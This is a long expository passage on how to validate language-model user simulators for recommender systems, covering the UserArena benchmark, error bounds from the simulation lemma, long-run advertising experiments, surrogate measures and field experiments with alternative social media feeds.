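Randomised exposure separates the effect of position on clicks from the effect of taste. The platform shows item A first to a random half of users and item B first to the other half. Suppose A gets 60 clicks per 100 viewers in first place and 42 in second, while B gets 42 in first place and 30 in second. The effect of position is that either item loses about 30 per cent of its clicks when it moves from first to second. The effect of taste is that A gets about 1.4 times as many clicks as B in the same position.

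The order has to be random because, in ordinary logs, the recommender has mostly put B at the top for people it predicted would prefer B.

An A/B test randomises whole recommendation policies, so it can check all of a simulator's rules at once. But if the simulator's prediction is wrong, the test does not identify the faulty rule. Randomising individual features of the list, such as order or artwork, helps the modeller find and correct the fault.

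### UserArena

*USERARENA*, a benchmark released in October 2026, brings most of these tests together. Zhao, Tang and colleagues collected shopping records from one of Asia's largest e-commerce platforms, covering 11,010 users, 64,729 sessions and about 578,000 actions of 13 types, from scrolling to buying. Each step links what was on the screen, some facts about the shopper and what the shopper did. The researchers also rebuilt the site's pages, so a simulated shopper can open a product that the real one ignored. The data link several visits for 5,768 users, who average about ten sessions and 86 actions each.

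The benchmark has five levels of fidelity:

- Level 0 checks whether the simulator's output is an action that the site can carry out.
- Level 1 checks whether the simulator takes the same next action as the real user.
- Level 2 compares the length of sessions and what shoppers do after viewing a product.
- Level 3 groups shoppers by past activity, tendency to buy and range of interests, then compares each group's behaviour with that of its real counterpart.
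- Level 4 compares overall click rates, rates of adding items to the cart, and how sessions end.

At level 1, the simulator starts each prediction from the real record, so one mistake can't lead to another. At levels 2 to 4, it runs freely until the session ends, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A fault such as trait interference might appear at level 3, because simulated users who browse more would also seem to like different things.

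In the main comparison, every simulator, including a new one called OPTD, ran on the same small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. To train OPTD, the researchers used one copy of the model as a teacher and another as a student. The teacher receives a summary, written by a larger model, of what the shopper wanted over the whole recorded session or series of visits, such as elegant designs from well-known brands. The summary leaves out specific products and actions. The student receives only the information available at that moment and generates its own response. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each word or part of a word towards the teacher's. A cap limits how much the summary can change the teacher's probabilities, because the student would otherwise learn to imitate decisions that depend on hindsight.

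Zhao and colleagues also had results from a live A/B test of two ranking policies. They ran both policies in simulation, with 5,000 simulated users each and a fixed catalogue. The outcome was clicks divided by the number of times items appeared. A score of 1 in the last column of the table would mean that the simulated effect was as large as the real one. The other columns come from the single-session tests.

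| Simulator | Correct next action | Error in average session length | Similarity of groups (1 is perfect) | Error in click rate | Simulated effect / real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32% | 1.7 actions | 0.87 | 0.3 points | 0.71 |
| STA | 29% | 1.8 actions | 0.80 | 10.8 points | 0.30 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 2.9 actions | 0.74 | 2.3 points | 0.19 |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 3.7 actions | 0.73 | 2.8 points | 0.16 |
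| AlignUSER | 25% | 6.5 actions | 0.64 | 10.5 points | 0.02 |

Customer-R1 ranked second at matching the click rate and predicting the next action, but it reproduced less than a fifth of the real effect. STA came closer to the real effect, even though its error in the click rate was nearly five times as large. The benchmark divides clicks by actions on the main page, while the live test divides them by items shown, so the two click rates are not quite the same measure. Even so, matching the overall click rate did not reliably indicate how simulated users would respond to a new policy.

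Session length and group similarity look like better guides, because both put the five simulators in the same order as the live test. But with five simulators, one live test and eight measures to choose from, the match could easily be chance. The order for group similarity no longer matches the live test on sessions that span several visits.

The researchers also tested language models with no special training on shoppers. Qwen3.5-2B barely responded to the new policy, showing 0.004 times the real effect. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna responded too strongly, showing 1.58 and 2.15 times the real effect. If the policy raised the real click rate by 1 percentage point, a platform relying on GPT-6-Luna would have expected a rise of more than 2 points. The larger models may overreact because they read every listing carefully and respond to improvements that a distracted shopper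 would scroll past.

Three human annotators often could not tell OPTD's simulated sessions from real ones. Shown 200 pairs, each with one real and one simulated session, they identified the simulated session 39 per cent of the time, chose the real one by mistake 26 per cent of the time, and were otherwise unsure. OPTD's sessions fooled the annotators more often than those of the other three simulators tested this way, but OPTD still missed more than a quarter of the policy's effect.

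### What one pair of policies can establish

A single live test can show that a simulator barely responds to a change of policy. A platform relying on AlignUSER or the untrained Qwen model here would have concluded that the new ranking had almost no effect.

The test provides much less evidence that OPTD is reliable. All eight simulators got the direction of the effect right, but a random guess would be right half the time. One pair of policies is too few to estimate how often a simulator would pick the better of two.

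Further tests would also show whether OPTD's error is consistent. If OPTD always gave about 0.7 of the real effect, a platform could divide its estimates by 0.7. No such correction would work if the ratio were 0.7 in one test, 1.5 in the next and −0.2 in a third.

Zhao and colleagues give neither the size of the real effect nor a margin of error for the ratios, so it is hard to know how far to trust the differences between simulators. Suppose each simulated user sees 20 items and clicks on 5 per cent of them. With 5,000 users per policy, the simulated difference in click rate between two policies would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points by chance. That error would shift the ratio by only about 0.05 if the real effect was 2 points, but by about 0.5 if it was 0.2 points, which is more than the gap between OPTD and STA.

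The researchers designed both OPTD and the benchmark, and they ran every rival simulator on a small model that the simulator's builders had not chosen. AlignUSER, for example, originally ran on a model with four times as many parameters. A rival team might get better results from its own simulator.

The test also covers just one kind of change, a new ranking of existing products, and measures only clicks. It does not show how simulated shoppers would react if sellers left the platform, or how they would behave over many months. A policy trained inside the simulator could lead to situations that neither of these two policies produced.

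### Fifty-five tests on one platform

A larger set of live tests would address some of these problems. Bougie and colleagues compared AlignUSER with 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. Each test had compared several recommendation methods, and the main outcome was the average number of pages people visited. They ran the simulator with each method, estimated the number of pages, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the real results. Like Kendall's tau, this correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. An extended version of AlignUSER, with a more elaborate memory and an extra step to check its decisions, had the highest correlation of the simulators tested.

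ContextSim, a later simulator, gives each simulated person a daily routine. A language model writes a schedule with activities, places, goals and a budget, and the person consults the recommender when it fits that schedule. In MovieLens records, activity peaks in the evening. ContextSim reproduces this peak, whereas simulated users in Agent4Rec and SimUSER are equally active at all hours. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi et al., 2026) also reports that ContextSim's results correlated more strongly with those of 55 A/B tests than earlier simulators' results did. To avoid leaking the test results, the researchers gave each simulated user only information from before the test.

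These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Both papers plot the correlations but do not give their numerical values. The papers also share three authors and describe the 55 tests in almost the same words. Two of those authors had already reported a correlation with 55 tests for SimUSER. All three results probably come from the same tests, so they cannot count as independent confirmation. If the team used these tests to choose which design to develop next, the later correlations may also be inflated.

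A high correlation does not guarantee that a simulator identifies the better policy. For example, 55 tests might each compare two policies with similar results, while results vary widely between tests. A simulator could predict the general level of results in every test, rank the worse policy higher each time, and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.9995 across all 110 policies. The papers do not make clear whether the researchers ranked all the policies' results together or ranked the differences within each test. A high correlation would be good evidence that the simulator can choose between policies only if they ranked the differences.

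A ranking also ignores the size of effects. A simulator that estimated every effect at 2 per cent of its real size would still rank them all correctly. This may partly explain why AlignUSER did well here and so badly on UserArena. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different platforms, outcomes and underlying models.

The number of pages visited is also an ambiguous measure of engagement on a food platform, because someone who looks at ten pages may be enjoying the choice or struggling to find something to eat.

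The ContextSim team also used the simulator to choose a recommender's settings, which they then deployed. The share of recommended items that people viewed rose from a baseline of 52.1 per cent to 58.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for settings chosen by a standard offline measure. This test is closer to the practical question than a correlation is. But the paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the deployment, and it does not explain how the researchers obtained satisfaction scores from live logs. The baseline's viewing share (0.521) and satisfaction score (3.82) are also identical to those in the AlignUSER paper for simulated film viewers using a standard algorithm, and its other three figures are very close. That may be a coincidence, but the result needs fuller reporting before anyone relies on it.

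### A simulated A/B test without a real one

Some simulators offer A/B testing but have not been compared with a live experiment. One example is A/B Agent, from *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated users look at film posters and move between a home page and detail pages. Each action uses up some of their energy, more so when the page doesn't interest them, and they leave when none remains.

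The researchers had these simulated users try five recommenders and compared the results with two measures they labelled "Real-World", recall and NDCG. Both were calculated from stored data, and no real person saw the new recommendations. To calculate recall, the researchers hid the last part of each person's history and counted how many of the hidden films appeared in the recommender's top 20. NDCG also gives credit for placing those films near the top.

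With GPT-4o playing the users, click rates broadly followed the offline ranking:

| Recommender | Simulated click rate | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.3% | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Most popular | 30.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| FM | 36.4% | 0.035 | 0.099 |
| AFN | 43.0% | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| DeepFM | 44.5% | 0.043 | 0.113 |

This shows that the simulated users could tell a good recommender from a random one. But a platform can compute recall and NDCG without a simulator, so reproducing their order adds little. The simulator would be most useful where offline measures are inconclusive, as with the two best recommenders here. DeepFM scores higher on recall and AFN scores higher on NDCG, so the stored data cannot show whether A/B Agent was right to rank DeepFM higher. Offline measures also give a recommender no credit for suggesting a film that someone would have loved but never came across.

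The order was the same with two other language models, but the click rates differed. Random recommendations got a click rate of 8.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 29.1 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least one of these must be far from the rate for real people, and recall cannot show which. The design also needs a capable model. Zhao and colleagues ran A/B Agent on Qwen3.5-2B for UserArena. When it replayed real sessions, only 41 per cent of its outputs were valid actions, so it failed even level 0.

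### How other generative simulations check themselves

These problems extend well beyond recommender systems. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. They proposed a minimum standard for validation with three parts:

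- The test should concern the mechanism or outcome that the model is meant to inform.
- The evidence should come from human data or experiments that researchers registered in advance, and not only from an impression of realism.
- The result should hold over several runs and, where possible, when important parameters change.

An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), counted how many papers used each of the main techniques. Twelve relied on human or language-model judges, 14 on resemblance to well-known social patterns, and 12 on comparison with human data. Only one relied mainly on internal checks such as varying the parameters. Some papers used more than one technique.

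When a simulation reproduces a known pattern, it can be easy to miss that the pattern is much too strong or too weak. In one of the reviewed simulations, agents on an imitation of Reddit tended to follow earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. Such a simulation might correctly show that early votes influence later ones but greatly overstate how much a platform would gain by hiding the early votes. The model may also have picked up the pattern from its training data, as with SimUSER's apparent mere-exposure effect.

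Larooij and Törnberg conclude that language models may make validation harder because their workings are opaque, their outputs vary from run to run and they have cultural biases. One person classified the papers in the review, which excluded simulations whose agents do not affect one another, so its counts do not describe recommender simulators specifically. But the standard also applies to those simulators. UserArena's live test meets the first two parts for claims about clicks, but it does not meet the third because it covers only one pair of policies and does not report variation between runs. A/B Agent uses human data, but not data about how people respond to a new recommender, so it does not meet the first part if its purpose is to replace A/B tests.

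### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They identify five problems with using language models to simulate research participants and argue that researchers can make progress on all of them:

- Too little diversity. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.
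- Bias, by which they mean systematic errors about particular social groups.
- Sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user.
- Alienness, where a model gives human-looking answers by a process unlike human thought.
- Poor generalisation to situations unlike those that researchers have already studied.

The last of these matters most for testing a new policy, because the test is meant to predict something that has not happened yet. A simulator could match every existing record and still get that prediction wrong.

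Their suggested remedies include adding long interviews with real people to the prompt, training on social science data, and asking the model to predict a person's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing the person. In one study they cite, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulated version of each. These versions predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. People are not perfectly consistent, so even an ideal simulator would sometimes miss a real shopper's next action. The 32 per cent that OPTD achieved on UserArena is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often a shopper would repeat the same choice.

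The strongest evidence for simulated users concerns responses to a change, which is what a policy comparison needs. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in average effects. Seventy experiments are far better evidence than one, and they suggest that language models can predict fairly well which interventions influence people. But predictions that were always twice as large as the real effects would account for all of the variation, so this figure does not rule out the overreaction that GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna showed. The experiments also used research participants, and people scrolling through a shopping site may behave differently.

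Anthis and colleagues think that researchers can already use such simulations, cautiously, for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. They expect wider use as models improve. UserArena only partly supports that expectation. A tiny general-purpose model showed almost no response, and much larger ones exaggerated it. Training the tiny model on data from real shoppers brought it closer to the truth than either. On this limited evidence, records of how people behave seem to help more than a more capable model. A stronger test would use several dozen live experiments, covering different kinds of policy change, whose results the simulator's builders had not seen. It would report how often the simulator correctly predicted which option did best and how far its estimate of each effect was from the measured size.

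## Checking predictions about the long run

The live tests of UserArena's simulators and AlignUSER measured clicks and pages viewed, which can change almost immediately under a new policy. A simulator could match both and still be badly wrong about users' welfare a year later. Small errors can build up from one simulated day to the next, and some real effects develop so slowly that they barely show in a test of a few weeks.

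### How small errors build up

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much small errors can change a long-run prediction. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, such as a user's satisfaction that day, and each reward counts *g* times as much as it would have one step earlier. The largest possible total is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 if g is 0.9 and 100 if g is 0.99.

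Now suppose the simulator gets the rewards right, but at each step has a chance of up to *e* of moving the user to the wrong next state, for example by making them quit when a real user would have stayed. At worst, the user loses everything they would have earned afterwards, which is at most 1/(1 − g). A mistake at the first step affects rewards from the second step onwards, so it adds at most g · e/(1 − g) to the error. A mistake at the second step adds at most g² · e/(1 − g), and so on. The sum is

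largest error = (g + g² + g³ + …) · e/(1 − g) = g · e/(1 − g)²

With e at 0.01, the error bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The sum overstates the danger, because it lets a simulated user go wrong again after they have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this. The chance that a simulated user is still on the right path after *t* steps is at least (1 − e)^t, and the exact worst case is

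1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g · (1 − e))

The last row of the table uses a discount that looks about a year ahead if each step is a day.

| Discount g | Largest possible total | Simple bound, e = 0.01 | Exact worst case, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.9973 | 365 | 1,329 | 286 |

Suppose, as a worst case, that real users never leave and enjoy every day fully, while simulated users have a 1 per cent chance each day of quitting for good and getting nothing from then on. The simulation looks roughly right after two weeks, when 87 per cent of the simulated users remain, but fewer than 3 per cent remain after a year.

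Most errors do less damage than this. If a simulator is off by one point a day, up or down at random, its errors typically add up to about 19 points over a year instead of 365. Errors also fade when people recover. If half of any error in a user's simulated mood disappears each day, a new error of 0.01 every day never builds up to more than 0.02. And if the simulator makes the same mistake under two policies, the mistake cancels when the policies are compared. But errors are unlikely to cancel when they all go in one direction and concern something irreversible, such as a channel closing.

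Using a simulator to choose a policy is riskier than using it to evaluate one. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the simulator can fall short of the actual best policy by up to twice the worst-case error, because the simulator may overvalue the chosen policy and undervalue the best one.

The lemma also requires *e* to hold in every situation, but modellers can usually measure it only in situations that appear in their logs. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma in which the error depends on both the simulator's inaccuracy and how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. A good fit to last year's logs is therefore less reassuring the more a new policy differs from last year's. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the bound can't be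 tightened much, so any improvement will have to come from training simulators differently.

### Twenty-one months of advertisements

The lemma cannot show how wrong a particular simulator is. To measure that, researchers need real experiments that lasted long enough, and one of the best comes from the music service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pandora varied the advertising that almost 35 million listeners heard between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1 per cent of listeners, got three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per interruption. A control group of 10 per cent kept the usual schedule. Everyone stayed in the same group for all 21 months.

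In practice the heaviest schedule delivered only 84 per cent more advertisements per hour than the lightest, partly because Pandora did not always have an advertisement to play. In the final month, listeners on the heaviest schedule spent 2.9 per cent less time listening than the control group, and those on the lightest spent 1.8 per cent more. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1 per cent.

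These effects grew over time, and the weekly differences stabilised only after 12 to 15 months. A 1 per cent increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02 per cent at first and by 0.07 per cent by the end. A test lasting a month or two would have underestimated the effect by a factor of about three.

Goli and colleagues also split the loss per extra advertisement into three parts. Listeners spent 0.4 per cent less time on each day they used Pandora, active listeners used it on 0.95 per cent fewer days, and the chance of listening at all in the final month fell by 0.92 per cent. A simulator that reproduced a day's listening perfectly but assumed that people came back as often as before would have missed more than four-fifths of the loss.

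Outcomes can also settle at different speeds, so no single waiting period is right for all of them. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, as it had in the earlier experiment, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months.

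Both experiments would make good tests for a simulator. Its builders could calibrate it on the first month and then predict the rest of the curve. Calibrating it on ordinary records, without random assignment, would be risky. When Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and applied standard statistical methods to the same listeners, they estimated that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions, although it actually increased them.

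The experiments were about advertisements, though, and people may react faster or slower to a change in recommendations. The experiments also changed only what listeners heard, so they give no evidence about how musicians would respond.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google has studied ads blindness, in which people who see poor advertisements slowly become less inclined to click on any. The opposite effect, after good advertisements, is called ads sightedness. An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate these effects, because if one group sees more advertisements than another, the difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of having more to click on with the gradual effect of learning to ignore them.

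*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate these effects. The first is a post-period, in which both groups get the same search page after several months of different treatment. Any remaining difference must come from what users learned earlier, but it can be measured only at the end.

The second design also shows the new version to a different group of people each day, for one day only. On any given day, this group and the long-running test group see the same version, but only the test group has had months to get used to it. The difference in behavior between the two groups measures learning while it is still happening.

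Google tried ten changes to the number and ranking of its advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Partly because of these studies, Google halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say had positive effects on both users and the business. A short test might well have favoured more advertisements. Suppose a platform shows 10 per cent more of them and people gradually become 15 per cent less likely to click on each one. Clicks rise by 10 per cent at first but eventually fall to 6.5 per cent below their original level.

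Exponential curves also show why a good match in the first month is weak evidence about the second year. Suppose a policy has an immediate benefit of 1 and a harm that builds up gradually:

effect after *t* months = 1 − b · (1 − e^(−t/T))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, *b* is the eventual size of the harm, and a larger *T* means the harm arrives more slowly. One simulator has b = 1 and T = 12, and another has b = 3 and T = 36. After a month both predict an effect of 0.92, so no realistic one-month test could tell them apart. After two years the first predicts a net benefit (+0.14) and the second a net harm (−0.46).

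The Facebook and YouTube tests of content quality described earlier both showed reversals of this kind. To reproduce either result, a simulator would need a fast process and a slow one that have opposite effects, and the modeller would need data on both.

### Surrogate measures

Few platforms can wait 21 months for an answer, so they look for a surrogate, a short-run signal that predicts a long-run outcome. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports a model that uses two such signals, the relevance of advertisements and the quality of the pages they lead to, to predict how willing people will later be to click on them. Both signals can be measured within a short test.

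The model predicted the effects of many changes to Google's advertising system, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict. Data were also scarce, even at Google, because each data point came from a study that usually lasted about three months. With so few data points, a model can easily fit past results by chance.

A surrogate works if it captures everything about the policy that matters for the outcome:

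P(long-run outcome | surrogate, policy) = P(long-run outcome | surrogate)

Two groups of users with the same surrogate value must have the same expected long-run outcome, whichever policy each group had. The relation between surrogate and outcome must also be the same for the new policy's users as in the data used to estimate it.

Clicks fail this test when a policy promotes clickbait. Suppose past users who clicked 10 per cent more in their first month were 2 percentage points more likely to be active a year later, because people who like a service both click more and stay longer. If clickbait raises clicks by 10 per cent, the surrogate predicts that the share of users active a year later will rise by 2 percentage points. But the extra clicks come from people who were tricked into clicking, so that share could easily fall.

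A simulator relies on a similar assumption whenever it reduces a person to a few numbers. If it records only tastes and recent activity, two users with the same tastes and activity have the same simulated future, even if one of them is fed up and about to leave. Adding a variable for frustration would help only if the modeller had data on how frustration builds up and what people do about it.

Simple corrections may be useful for a narrow class of changes. If Pandora wanted to test another advertising schedule, it could reasonably guess the long-run effect on listening by multiplying the first month's effect by three, but it would have no good reason to use the same multiplier for a new way of choosing songs.

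### Nine years without advertisements

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a platform exempts from a change, sometimes for years. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of about 0.5 per cent of its users, who see almost no advertisements. Facebook assigns people to the group when they open an account, so they have never used the version with the usual advertisements.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to test whether ads make people worse off. In spring 2022 they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries. They offered each person a single amount, between 5 and 100 dollars, to give up Facebook for a month. They carried out the choices of a random 2 per cent, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

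People who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than people who did not, but the two groups valued it about equally. The median person would have given up Facebook for a month for $31.04 in the group that saw advertisements and $31.95 in the group that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in the final version of the paper, with 53,083 users.

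A simulation that equated welfare with time spent would have shown a clear loss from advertising. The survey provides no evidence of a loss, but it doesn't quite rule out one proportional to the fall in time spent. Such a loss would be about 3 dollars, just inside the 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from a loss of 3.06 dollars to a gain of 1.25 dollars.

The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If ads had driven away the people who disliked them most, the remaining users would look more content than the original group. This is the problem with averaging over survivors described earlier. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

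Nine years of data from the holdout cannot show what Facebook would be like without advertisements, because 99.5 per cent of users still saw them. The company therefore had nearly the same revenue to spend, and creators had the same reasons to post. However long a holdout runs, it measures only the effect on the people in it.

### Wellbeing in feed experiments

Surveys of wellbeing and satisfaction are less common than records of activity, but some recent experiments include both. The largest comparison of alternative feeds is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. It assigned each person at random to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives:

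- Uprank Bridging promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- A second version of it also demoted insults and outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that contradicted common beliefs about Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones likely to interest people in both parties.
- Add News inserted articles from 95 credible news organisations.

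Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their wellbeing did not change detectably.

Individual feeds also did better on some measures than on others. Add News had the largest estimated effect on hostility, reducing it by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also had one of the largest declines in users' experience, at 0.068 standard deviations. It did not significantly improve users' knowledge of the news.

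Stray and colleagues think they probably measured the effects that remain after users adapt to these feeds, because adapting to a change usually takes about three months. Pandora's listeners took more than a year, so this is uncertain. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so effects on wellbeing might be larger if someone's whole feed changed.

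Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated something close to Add News. Their 13,835 simulated users, all run on GPT-4o-mini, saw 20 feeds of 40 real tweets each. Adding two news posts to each feed raised news from 1.1 to 7.6 per cent of what they liked, shared, commented on or followed. Moving those two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8 per cent.

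The researchers compared the effect of adding news with the effect found in an earlier experiment on people. Both effects were positive and of similar size relative to how much news each study added. This is a better check than most simulations get, but it compared likes and comments in the simulation with news watching in the human study. It also did not cover the effect of position, which was by far the largest result. That effect could partly reflect how a language model handles a long list, since each simulated user read the whole feed at once. The analysis left out simulated users who never did anything, which probably made simulated users look more responsive on average.

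Above all, the simulation measured only engagement. It could correctly predict that people would interact with added news, but not that they might like the service a little less, as happened in the field experiment.

The timing of questions about feelings also matters. In an experiment published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw on X for ten days. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw more of it reported more anger and sadness while using the site, but the effect did not appear when they were asked later, away from the site. A language model that gives a satisfaction score after each page is imitating the answers people give while using a site. A modeller who adds up such scores over a year assumes that momentary feelings accumulate into lasting ones, which this experiment does not support.

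Deactivation experiments, in which people leave a platform, test a much larger change than feed experiments do. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced people's political polarisation, whereas switching from Meta's algorithmic feeds to chronological ones in 2020 had no detectable effect on it. Modellers therefore cannot use results from people who quit to calibrate a simulation of people who stay and see a different feed.

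### Chronological feeds, simulated and real

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, without predicting what each person will like. Researchers have both simulated such feeds and tested them on real users, so we can compare the results.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform on which GPT-4o-mini played 500 users based on respondents to a US election survey. Users could post, repost and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The strangers' posts were popular ones in the basic version and the most recent ones in the chronological version. The researchers ran each version five times, for 10,000 steps.

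Gauthier and colleagues ran a field experiment on X in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. The Meta study, which they summarise, was a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election.

| Outcome | Chronological feed in the simulation | Chronological feed in the field |
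|---|---|---|
| Concentration of attention | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203 | Posts shown on X had 2,781 likes on average instead of 13,212 |
| Following like-minded people | No reduction | No significant change in whom people followed on X after leaving the algorithmic feed |
| Prominence of strong partisans | Partisanship and influence became more closely linked | Political activists wrote 21.5 per cent of posts shown on X instead of 27.3 per cent |
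| Engagement | Time spent could not change | Lower on Meta's platforms; slightly lower on X, but not significantly |
| Polarisation of attitudes | Not measured | No detectable effect on either company's platforms |
| Wellbeing | Not measured | No significant effect on X |

The simulation and the evidence from X agree most clearly about attention. In the simulation, the Gini index fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, because popularity no longer gave posts extra visibility. On X too, the chronological feed showed people posts that were much less popular. But that comparison covers only what feeds contained while most of the platform still used the algorithm, so it does not show that followers would become more evenly spread if everyone switched.

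The results on partisans seem to conflict. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more once an algorithm no longer filters the feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's chronological feed contained fewer posts from political activists than its algorithmic feed, and that people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. However, Larooij and Törnberg measured whether strongly partisan users had more followers and reposts, while Gauthier and colleagues measured who wrote the posts and whom people followed. Activists are also not necessarily more extreme than other users. In the basic simulation, partisanship was only weakly correlated with follower count, at 0.11.

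The simulated chronological feed also differed from X's. Half of its posts came from accounts the user didn't follow, while X's showed posts from accounts the user already followed. This matters for any result about whom people follow, because the simulated users kept discovering new accounts through their feeds. The simulated algorithm was also much cruder than X's, since it promoted popular posts without learning what each person liked.

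The starting points also differed. The simulated users built their network during the run, so the simulation is closer to a test of how a platform would have developed if it had always been chronological. The people on X already followed a set of accounts. Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, while those who switched the other way showed no significant change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm led them to, although the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in other ways.

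The simulation's bridging feed has a closer counterpart in the field, because Larooij and Törnberg's simulation and Stray and colleagues' field study both used Google's Perspective classifiers to find constructive posts. In the simulation, the bridging feed lowered the share of links between users that were within the same political side from about 92 per cent to about 87 per cent. In the field, promoting constructive posts did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties on its own, but promoting them while demoting toxic posts reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. Both results suggest a modest benefit, though on different outcomes.

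None of this confirms or refutes the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg present it as a starting point for further work and acknowledge that it leaves out users' experience. They also point out in a review of the field that different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern, so the simulation's realistic-looking echo chambers are not strong evidence that real ones have the same cause.

A fairer test would have the simulation repeat the experiment on X. Simulated users would start with established lists of accounts, a small share would switch feeds while the rest kept theirs, and the researchers would compare the same outcomes after seven weeks. This test is demanding because, among the real users, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effect of switching it on. A simulation in which opinions depended only on the current feed's content would fail it.

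## Moving a policy from the simulator to a live platform

A platform can use a simulator to evaluate a policy its engineers have already written, or to search for the best policy among many. Evaluation is safer, as the worst-case error bounds suggested, because the simulator's errors did not affect which policy was chosen.

New YouTube Music users scroll through a list of artists, select the ones they like and press "Done" when they are finished. An algorithm chooses which artists to show next. Testing these algorithms live is risky because people join only once, and a newcomer put off by a bad version may never come back. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated newcomers to test the algorithms on first.

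Hsu and colleagues started with existing users and treated the artists each user played most in their first weeks as that user's true tastes. They trained one model to generate similar sets of favourites for simulated users, and another to predict how likely a user with given favourites is to select an artist or stop. The training data came from several policies, to prepare the models for unfamiliar ones. The simulated users interacted with YouTube's production software. The researchers report that the simulation reliably predicted how new algorithms would perform on key metrics after launch.

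The method learns tastes only from people who stayed. Those who left without listening to anything have no favourites to learn from, although a better first experience might have helped them most. What people play later also depends partly on what the old algorithm led them to select, but Hsu and colleagues expect this influence to shrink as people search and explore for themselves.

### Why the best policy in a simulator disappoints

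Suppose a platform scores 100 equally good policies, and the simulator's error for each is independent and random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will overstate its policy's quality by about 2.5 on average, because that is the average of the largest of 100 such errors. With ten policies the figure is 1.5, and with 10,000 it is 3.9. If the platform had picked a policy before scoring them, the expected error would be zero. Running the simulator with more random seeds would not correct these errors, because they come from the simulator's rules.

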